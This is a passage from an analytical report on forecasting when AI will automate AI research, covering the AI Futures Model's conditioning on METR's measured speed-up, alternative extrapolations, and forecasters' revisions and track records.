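| The full factor of 2 applied to the measured trend | 1.8 months | 11 months |

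The first row already includes AI's help with research, so a forecaster who extends a recent trend assumes only that the speed-up from AI won't grow, not that it will end.

Kwa's model avoids the problem by setting the speed of software progress in January 2026, when AI was already doing some of the research, to the observed rate. Only automation beyond that month's level makes progress faster in the model.

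The AI Futures Model accounts for AI's past help with research through effective compute. If AI has been helping, effective compute has grown faster than it would have with people alone, so each doubling of the horizon must have taken more of it. When AI's help later increases, the model speeds up the growth of effective compute but keeps the amount needed for each doubling the same.

As a shortcut, the first version assumed that effective compute was growing at the rate people would have achieved without AI. This made each doubling look too easy, and the model then added AI's help on top, so it forecast AC too early. The error was small in December 2025, when AI sped up software research by only about 10% under Lifland's parameters. The group removed the shortcut in August because the assumption was becoming less accurate.

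A forecast can also double-count AI's past help by misreading why the trend has sped up. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, and a forecaster might take that as a sign that each doubling is getting easier. If AI-assisted research caused some of the speedup, a model that includes both easier doublings and faster research will count that part twice. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought it more likely that horizons had sped up because companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, which easier doublings would not explain, since that argument applies only to time horizons.

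By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The recent doubling time already includes that speed-up, so dividing it by 1.7 would count the speed-up twice and cut a forecast wait from 22 months to 13, even if AI provided no additional help.

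## Conditioning a model on a measured speed-up

You can select the simulated futures in which AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 and see when they reach each milestone, instead of dividing a forecast wait by 1.7. Lifland and colleagues did this on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They kept the AI Futures Model's equations and parameter ranges unchanged and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate.

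### How the filter works

For each simulated run, the forecaster records how much AI is speeding up progress in November 2026 and when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives. After thousands of runs, the forecaster keeps only those with a speed-up close to the measured one. The median SAR date among those runs is the new forecast.

The forecast date moves because the parameter values that produce a large speed-up now also tend to produce early milestones. Suppose AI's research ability improves quickly in 1,000 of 10,000 runs and slowly in the other 9,000. If 20% of the fast runs and 2% of the slow ones match the measured speed-up, 200 fast runs and 180 slow ones remain. The share of fast runs rises from 10% to 53% without anyone changing a parameter by hand. The method also counts the speed-up only once, because every remaining run already includes it.

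### From a doubled pace to 1.7

METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the increase in pace. Since the pace doubled, adding 80% of the increase to the original pace would give an AI-caused speed-up of 1.8. The figure of 1.7 fits a calculation that multiplies the effects of the causes rather than adding them. If other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the original, AI must have multiplied that by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. Splitting the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar result, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

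The choice of formula matters much less than METR's inputs. If AI's share is still 80%, the low end of METR's range for the pace (1.3) implies an AI-caused speed-up of about 1.2, and the high end (3) implies 2.1 to 2.4, depending on the formula. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. That would put the AI-caused speed-up at about 1.5.

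METR's measurement also differs from the model's pace of progress, because METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, while the model uses a single pace for AI progress as a whole. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls it unclear how well METR's findings apply to more complex work.

### What the surviving runs predict

Among runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for a SAR is February 2027, only three months later.

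Lifland and colleagues explain that AI in these runs usually has good research taste already. In the median case, its taste matches that of a median human researcher by September 2026. In the model, further automation also speeds up the remaining progress from there.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI had such good taste by September. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which points to weaker taste. If AI's taste is well below a median researcher's, many of the surviving runs are wrong about AI's current taste as well as about the future.

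#### Why a second observation makes the date later

The group then also required an AI-caused speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and the predicted dates moved later because this requirement removes the runs with the steepest climbs and keeps those that started higher and rose more gently. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but most runs that reach 1.7 by November climb even faster. In the model, AI was likely to be helping only a little in 2026, so a run usually had to rise sharply from a low level to reach 1.7.

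The next table is an invented example. It assumes that the gain from AI (the speed-up minus one) doubles at a steady rate, and that a SAR arrives when the speed-up reaches 5. Every row has a speed-up of 1.7 in November.

| Speed-up in May 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.6 months | March 2027 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 months | April 2027 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 months | July 2027 |

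The lower the speed-up was in May, the earlier the SAR arrives. An error of 0.1 in the May figure moves the date by about three months, so the second observation needs to be accurate too.

METR's doubling covers the whole year to October 2026. If the pace was already double in May and AI contributed a factor of only 1.2, other causes must have contributed about 1.7. By November AI contributed 1.7, leaving only 1.2 for everything else. METR does think that other causes mattered more at first, but it would be quite a coincidence if they faded just fast enough to keep the total steady. If they didn't, the current pace may differ from the year's average, and 1.7 would be the wrong number to filter on.

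### The simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues also used several methods that don't need the full model.

| Method | SAR arrives | Does growing help from AI speed up later progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | No |
| Share of research automated | Late 2027 | No |
| Uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Partly, because each point adds more uplift than the last |
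| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | No |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Yes, and it assumes an intelligence explosion |
| Model filtered on November | February 2027 | Yes |

The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AI keeps progressing at its recent pace and calculates when AI's research taste will be good enough for a SAR. The two dates differ because only one accounts for uncertainty in the parameters. The method is close to extending the present trend, and it still puts a SAR in 2027. A forecaster can therefore accept a 2027 date without believing that progress will accelerate further.

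The result depends on how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows. In August, the three forecasters' central estimates of this rate ranged from 2.3 to 3 on the model's scale. If the required improvement is the same, a wait of eight months at the higher rate becomes more than ten months at the lower rate.

The automation method extrapolates from Anthropic's record of how much of its research and development AI does at different levels of independence. The forecast date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. As a rough check, a straight line through Anthropic's figures for the work Claude led (under 1% in February, 26% in August) reaches 100% in about February 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 99% around June 2027. The group's answer of late 2027 lies between them. But Claude did this work under human supervision, so even 100% wouldn't necessarily mean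 that Anthropic would rather lose all its researchers than do without AI.

The method based on index points starts from how much AI's contribution to software research grows with each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Lifland and colleagues infer that each point has recently multiplied this contribution by a larger factor than before, and they extend the increase in a straight line. If the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the past year is accurate, the method forecasts a SAR in December 2027. A lower starting point again makes the forecast earlier. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, all of the speed-up has happened since then, so the rise was steeper and the date moves to July.

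The self-reported uplift gives the latest date, mid-2028, even though staff may well be exaggerating it. Lifland and colleagues accept this possibility, but they also think the exponential curve may be too conservative. These errors would move the date in opposite directions, and they don't know how large either one is.

Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI software research sets off a self-sustaining explosion. The group infers that a SAR would have to come before that, in 2027. This can't support the claim that an explosion will happen, because the model assumes it.

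The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use Anthropic's own data, whether index scores, staff polls or the company's estimates of how much work Claude leads. If Anthropic's scores exaggerate its progress, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

### A speed-up the model had almost ruled out

In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would reach that level, and even fewer would be close to both 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November.

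The median is noisy when few runs survive. With 400 surviving runs, chance alone could put the sample median anywhere from about the 45th to the 55th percentile of the distribution you are trying to measure, and with 40, anywhere from about the 34th to the 66th. The group could easily fix this by running the simulation more times.

More runs would not improve the parameter ranges, though. The runs that pass the filter come from unusual combinations of values, often near the ends of several ranges at once. Forecasters usually think hardest about the middle of a range and may choose its ends mostly out of habit. Slightly widening one parameter's range could greatly change which runs pass the filter while barely changing the original median.

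#### Doubting the measurement

The filter treats 1.7 as a fact, but METR's estimate is uncertain, and the model implies that a smaller speed-up was much more likely beforehand. Suppose the true figure is either 1.2 or 1.7, the model gives 1.7 a 4% chance, and METR was five times as likely to report its result if the truth was 1.7. The odds of 1.7 are then 4 × 5 to 96, a probability of about 17%. METR's result would have to be 50 times as likely under the higher figure to raise that probability to 68%.

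A forecaster who trusts either the August model or the measurement therefore has good reason to doubt the other, but the February 2027 date depends on both being right.

#### Doubting the model

Suppose you were 90% confident in the model in August and gave the other 10% to some alternative in which a speed-up this large had a 30% chance. If you accept METR's finding, your confidence in the model should fall to about 55%:

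0.9 × 4% ÷ (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30%) ≈ 55%

The filter doesn't constrain the date under the alternative, which now has nearly half the probability. That date could be earlier or later than February 2027.

It could be later because the model may understate how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the model predicts smaller research speed-ups before full coding automation than its predecessor did. A run with a large speed-up is therefore usually one where AI can already do nearly all the coding, so a SAR is close. But if AI can speed up research substantially while it is still far from that point, a speed-up of 1.7 is a much weaker sign that a SAR is near. The filter relies on the model's assumption that large speed-ups usually come near full coding automation, which METR's finding puts in doubt.

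### Where the model may have gone wrong

Lifland and colleagues tried different parameter values and changes to the model itself to find the cause of the mismatch. They call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates is the model's treatment of coding by AI close to the Automated Coder (AC) level, which had become more cautious in the December version.

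The estimate of how much AI was helping in August may have been too low. Lifland and colleagues had set Kokotajlo's coding uplift at 2, partly because Greenblatt had privately estimated that AI was speeding up research labour as a whole by a factor of 1.7. With Greenblatt's constants, a labour uplift of 1.7 raises the overall pace of progress to only about 1.2 times what it would be without AI, and raising the pace to 1.7 times takes a labour uplift of about 3.7. Either AI's help with research labour more than doubled within a few months, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

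The group's own scorecard points to a similar problem. In August, the group judged that the world was moving at about 70–90% of the speed in its AI 2027 scenario, with AI's contribution to research among the measures furthest behind. In November, it calculated that the AI-caused speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have jumped in under three months, but a change of method probably explains part of the difference. The group used its own estimate of AI's help to researchers in August, but in November it used METR's estimate of the pace and of AI's share in it.

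If the August estimate was too low, correcting it would bring the dates forward, though not necessarily to February 2027. A higher starting level means AI's help has been growing more slowly than in the filtered runs, as in the example with the May figures. To find out how much this matters, the group would need to correct the model and then count how many of its unfiltered runs match METR's findings.

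### The forecast the group settled on

Lifland and colleagues all now expect a SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. They did not adopt the filtered median as their forecast. METR's assessment was the biggest influence on their views, but not the only one. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

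The new forecast is a fairly modest change for Kokotajlo, whose August parameters already gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland moved much further. In August his median for an AC, an easier milestone than a SAR, was January 2030, and he gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027.

The forecast for TED-AI also depends on an assumption about how soon it follows a SAR. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. If TED-AI has to come after a SAR, these forecasts imply about a 71% chance that TED-AI follows by the end of 2027 if a SAR arrives that year. If that chance were 30%, the chance of TED-AI in 2027 would fall to 21%, while the SAR forecast would stay the same.

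The November wording allows for minor slowdowns, which the August forecasts did not, but that difference is far too small to explain Lifland's move.

### If the speed-up is smaller

Two lower figures for the AI-caused speed-up are easy to defend. METR found a pace of 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and if AI caused 80% of that acceleration, the AI-caused speed-up is about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that the trade-offs OpenAI's researchers reported imply an overall speed-up from AI of only 1.10–1.12.

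The next table is an illustration, not a result from the AI Futures Model. As before, it assumes that a SAR arrives when AI makes progress five times as fast, and that the gain from AI doubles at a steady rate. A doubling time of 3.3 months matches the rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. The five-month doubling time is the one Kokotajlo used in August for coding uplift, which may grow at a different rate from the overall speed-up.

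| AI-caused speed-up in November 2026 | SAR if the gain doubles every 3.3 months | SAR if it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | July 2027 | November 2027 |
| 1.3 | November 2027 | June 2028 |
| 1.1 | May 2028 | January 2029 |

Lowering the measured speed-up from 1.7 to 1.3 delays the forecast date by about 1.2 doublings of the gain, and lowering it to 1.1 delays the date by 2.8. These delays don't depend on the assumption that a SAR arrives at a speed-up of five, because a higher threshold would make all the dates later by the same number of doublings.

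The table assumes that a smaller speed-up today doesn't change how fast the gain is growing. That makes sense if METR's method exaggerates every measurement of the gain by the same proportion, including May's. But if the May figure of 1.2 is right and only the November figure should be 1.3, the gain has grown by half in six months, and its doubling time is about ten months. The SAR date in this example then moves from July 2027 to January 2030. Under these assumptions, an error in one measurement moves the date far more than a proportional error in both.

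The straight-line methods are less sensitive, and for them it matters whether the *total* speed-up is smaller or only AI's share of it. Suppose a SAR is ten months away, in September 2027, at double the old pace. It then needs 20 months of progress at the old pace. If the total pace is really 1.4 times the old one, the wait is about 14 months, until January 2028. If the pace has doubled but AI contributed only a factor of 1.1, with extra experiment compute responsible for most of the rest, the date stays at September 2027 as long as the other causes keep up their contribution. If their contribution ended immediately, leaving only AI's factor of 1.1, the wait would be about 18 months, until May 2028.

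## How forecasters weigh the two drivers

Most forecasters consider both benchmark trends and signs that AI is speeding up research, but few say how much weight they give each. One way to find out is to ask them for the same forecast under several conditions and see which conditions change the answer.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study called *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) with eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events in general. The participants estimated how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress would have to be three times as fast as it was in those six years.

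| Condition | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some were much more sceptical |

(The percentages are medians.)

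The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18% when they assumed that AI could beat people at month-long projects. This multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so they treated such a result as fairly strong evidence of a coming acceleration. The AI experts' median hardly moved. They may have expected AI to manage these projects anyway, but they also thought it could probably do so without tripling the pace of progress by 2029. They gave much more weight to a panel's judgement that AI could replace researchers, which is more direct evidence of AI-accelerated research.

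The prospect of AI beating RE-Bench barely changed either group's forecasts, mostly because people already expected it to happen by 2027. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Another also thought a high score might not carry over to other work, because they expected companies to train their models for the test, even if unintentionally.

The deadline also kept the answers low. A two-year period ending before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. If progress ran at its 2018–2024 rate throughout 2027, it would have to be five times as fast in 2028 to fit six years of growth into two.

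By November 2026 the outcome looked more likely. Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since April 2024 as before, and METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before that date. Multiplying the two gives 3.6 times the rate before April 2024, or 2.7 times with METR's lower figure for all developers. This is only a rough comparison, because it combines two different indexes and assumes their points track effective compute. The faster pace would also have to last two years.

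With so few participants, a couple of different answers could have changed any of these medians. The two groups disagreed far more about consequences than about speed. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5%, while the experts' were all above 18%, and the gap remained even when forecasters assumed a tenfold acceleration.

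### What made forecasters change their dates

Forecasters' actual revisions show how they respond to evidence they didn't choose. Eli Lifland's revisions are among the best documented. The table gives his median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Date of forecast | Median for TED-AI | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the AI 2027 model, and higher RE-Bench scores than he expected |
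| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished AI 2027 models |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to those models, and METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

During 2025, Lifland moved his median forecast four years later, although AI progress had not slowed. Most of his reasons concerned how he modelled AI progress, the exception being METR's trial, which suggested that AI was helping programmers less than they thought. He didn't say how much of the two-year move in July came from the trial and how much from fixing the model.

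The April 2026 revision came from benchmarks. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from 2032 to mid-2030. Both had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to four months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

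A simple calculation suggests that the shorter doubling time moved Kokotajlo's date more than the lower requirement did. If the 80% horizon is one hour and every doubling takes 5.5 months, the horizon reaches three working years in 69 months. If every doubling takes four months, that falls to 50 months, and lowering the requirement to one working year reduces it to 44. The revision in the full model was smaller because later doublings take less time in that model, so the wait was shorter to begin with.

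The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies, who kept saying that automated AI research was coming soon. If nobody at the companies had expected an AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some people there did expect one had to count as slight evidence that it would.

In August, Lifland and colleagues switched to relying mainly on coding uplift, but their dates moved only slightly. Kokotajlo moved the model's AC date a month earlier because the world seemed to be moving at about 75% of the speed in AI 2027, a pace that would put AC in mid-2027. The big change came in November, when METR's assessment of Anthropic persuaded the whole group that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Within seven months, the group's main reason for shortening its timelines changed from the benchmark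 slope to a measured acceleration of research.

Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecasts in both directions because of benchmarks. In August 2025, he wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2029 now seemed "substantially less likely". He had thought the best models might have a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two. The horizon's doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, but he noted that the data also fit a one-time bump from OpenAI's o3 model, followed by growth at close to the old rate.

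Growth didn't return to the old rate. By early 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time in 2025 was roughly 3.5 months, and three new models in a row had exceeded his expectations. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

Greenblatt's biggest mistake was about software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long. An AI can write tests for such a task and keep fixing its work until they pass, so an occasional bad decision doesn't ruin the project. Greenblatt had seen AIs complete software projects that would take a person months.

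Greenblatt expected this skill to speed up AI research only moderately, because most of that research requires expensive experiments or good judgement. AI's judgement was still poor in many fields and was improving more slowly than its other abilities. He also warned against counting the speed-up twice, since his forecast already assumed that progress would accelerate as AI got closer to automating research.

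### Positions after November 2026

By late November, the main disagreement was about what happens once AI can do most AI research. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

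Erdil expects AI progress to continue, and by the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether software improvements alone will set off an intelligence explosion. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years because he thinks there isn't enough evidence that the feedback loop would last long. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

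Erdil's median of 2040 combines very different futures, like the single numbers discussed at the start. According to Patel's summary, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029. If you treat that as the same milestone as full automation, a 2040 median puts 30 of the remaining 80 percentage points between 2029 and 2040. If no explosion came before 2029, Erdil would then give automation only a 37.5% chance of arriving by 2040, so his median would be later than 2040. Good evidence of an explosion could move his median more than a decade earlier.

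Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. He spoke as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). One in three is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for TED-AI before 2028, but Christiano is forecasting a harder milestone, AI that is *much* better than people at almost everything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's view changed because of METR's finding about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month.

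Patel also changed his mind because of mathematics. He had argued that big companies hadn't reorganized their work around language models because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of them (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

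Patel argues that AI research suits today's models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want proofs, but they also want new concepts and theories, which AI has rarely produced. AI companies mostly want to know which methods make training cheaper or models smarter, and care less about why those methods work. An AI that tirelessly combines known ideas and tests the results could be enormously valuable to them. Patel also cites direct evidence of faster research, including METR's assessment and OpenAI's finding that its heaviest users' daily spending on coding agents rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 over the summer.

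The comparison with mathematics is weakest on the resources needed to check a result. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing a new training method may take a large training run. This is an example of Greenblatt's distinction between tasks that take few resources to check and tasks that are merely possible to check. AI's success in mathematics is good evidence that it will invent many promising methods, but weaker evidence that companies will have enough chips to find out which ones work.

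In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts much of the evidence for faster research but rejects the conclusion that it will lead to general superintelligence. He expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models across many chips. This would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think it would make the models dramatically different in nature. On that view, a large labour uplift could bring AC closer without bringing TED-AI much closer.

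Karthik Tadepalli, who doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027, makes a similar point about the step from SAR to TED-AI. He also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, for the reasons given earlier. He therefore disputes both the size of the speedup from AI-accelerated research and how far it reaches.

Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast is much closer to the AI Futures Project's than their wording suggests. Mowshowitz puts a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", while Kokotajlo told Patel that fully automated AI research was slightly more likely than not that year. Their estimates may be only ten percentage points apart. If nobody slows down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

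The gap between a forecaster's medians for two milestones can also overstate how long the second is expected to take after the first. In early 2026, Greenblatt's medians for AI research parity and TED-AI were about 3.5 years apart. (Parity is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.) But if parity came before 2035, his median for the time from parity to TED-AI was only about 1.75 years. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up to push the later median further out.

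### How earlier forecasts turned out

If forecasters have been wrong in a consistent direction, you might want to adjust their current dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
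|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard maths problems | 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |
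| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | None by October 2026, according to Todd |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a good rule would have been to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. One of the boldest company forecasts, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, has little time left to come true. Greenblatt had given it about a 6% chance, according to Redwood Research.

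Some forecasts failed almost immediately. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them. The experts were clearly too pessimistic, but the five years of progress they expected amounted to only a few more problems.

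Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows that it can be hard to tell when a forecast has failed. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* replaced the 24-hour forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours.

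METR's November estimate was up to 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would grow to about 35 hours by the end of the year, within Cotra's original range. METR had switched to harder tasks in the meantime, so the best models might have a much longer horizon on the kind of tasks Cotra had in mind. Still, the January forecast looks better than it did in March, and the correction may have gone too far.

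### Whether past underestimates justify earlier dates

Many of the forecasts in Todd's table were too slow, but these mistakes aren't independent. If ten unrelated forecasts each had an even chance of being too slow, all ten would be too slow only about once in a thousand times. If all ten instead depended on whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and forecasters gave that about even odds, all ten would be too slow about half the time. Todd says many of his forecasts lay about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so one wrong guess about the trend made several forecasts too slow.

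A forecaster who has already fixed a mistake shouldn't correct for it again. If someone used a seven-month doubling time in early 2025 and now uses 3.6 months, bringing the date forward further because "AI always beats my forecasts" would count the same error twice. Todd had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The accuracy of forecasts made since the correction is therefore a better test of whether a forecaster still needs to adjust.

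Whether forecasters should move their dates earlier or later also depends on how their past forecasts turned out. A superforecaster whose benchmark predictions repeatedly came true early has some reason to expect faster progress. Someone who relied on the AI 2027 scenario has less reason, because by August actual progress was somewhat behind it. Kokotajlo adjusts by slowing the rest of the scenario to match the pace so far. Adjusting for past errors can move a date in either direction, which makes it better than a general rule that AI will progress faster than expected.

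Forecasters who predict benchmarks well may not predict the later milestones well. Forecasters underestimated test scores, but they correctly predicted that the economy would mostly continue as before. TED-AI requires abilities that today's benchmarks measure poorly, so past underestimates of benchmark scores are weaker evidence about TED-AI than about AC.

### Whether people shorten more readily than they lengthen

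Tadepalli suspects that people responded more strongly to METR's finding than they would have to the opposite result. The revisions described here show some willingness to lengthen timelines. In 2025, Lifland moved his TED-AI forecast to a date four years later, and Greenblatt lengthened his own timelines that August. Both shortened them again only after models had beaten their expectations.

Forecasters can also be right to respond unevenly, because an unlikely finding should move a forecast much more than its absence would. The August version of the AI Futures Model had almost ruled out a speed-up as large as the one METR implied, so anyone who trusted that model would have had little reason to lengthen their timeline if METR had found nothing unusual.

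Another explanation, from Mowshowitz, is that many people were catching up on evidence they should have used months earlier, such as the companies' statements that their research was speeding up. If so, the direction of the revisions was right, but their size reflects how long people had waited more than how much METR had discovered. Mowshowitz also worries that some people overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

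Even a forecaster who follows the rules of probability perfectly may shorten their timeline more often than they lengthen it, because delays can be much longer than the most likely outcome. Suppose a milestone depends on two obstacles, one after the other, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking six. The average wait is three years for each, or six in total. If the first obstacle takes one year, the expected total falls by two years to four. If it takes six, the expected total rises by three years to nine. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to zero.

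Greenblatt explains that his timelines would have shortened even if time horizons had started growing faster than exponentially exactly when he expected, because they were long partly to allow for the chance that many things would go slowly. Similarly, AI Futures Project told a reader that its forecasters will probably become more confident if timelines start to look shorter. They may become less confident if timelines start to look longer, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

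A fair test would therefore consider the size of revisions as well as their number. Over many revisions, the average change in a forecaster's *expected* date should be close to zero, even if most changes are towards earlier dates. The published revisions aren't yet enough to test this, because there are only a handful for each person and most give medians, whose changes don't have to average close to zero. Changes in the probability of reaching a milestone by a fixed date do, so forecasters could make the test much easier by publishing that probability every quarter, including quarters when nothing surprising happens.
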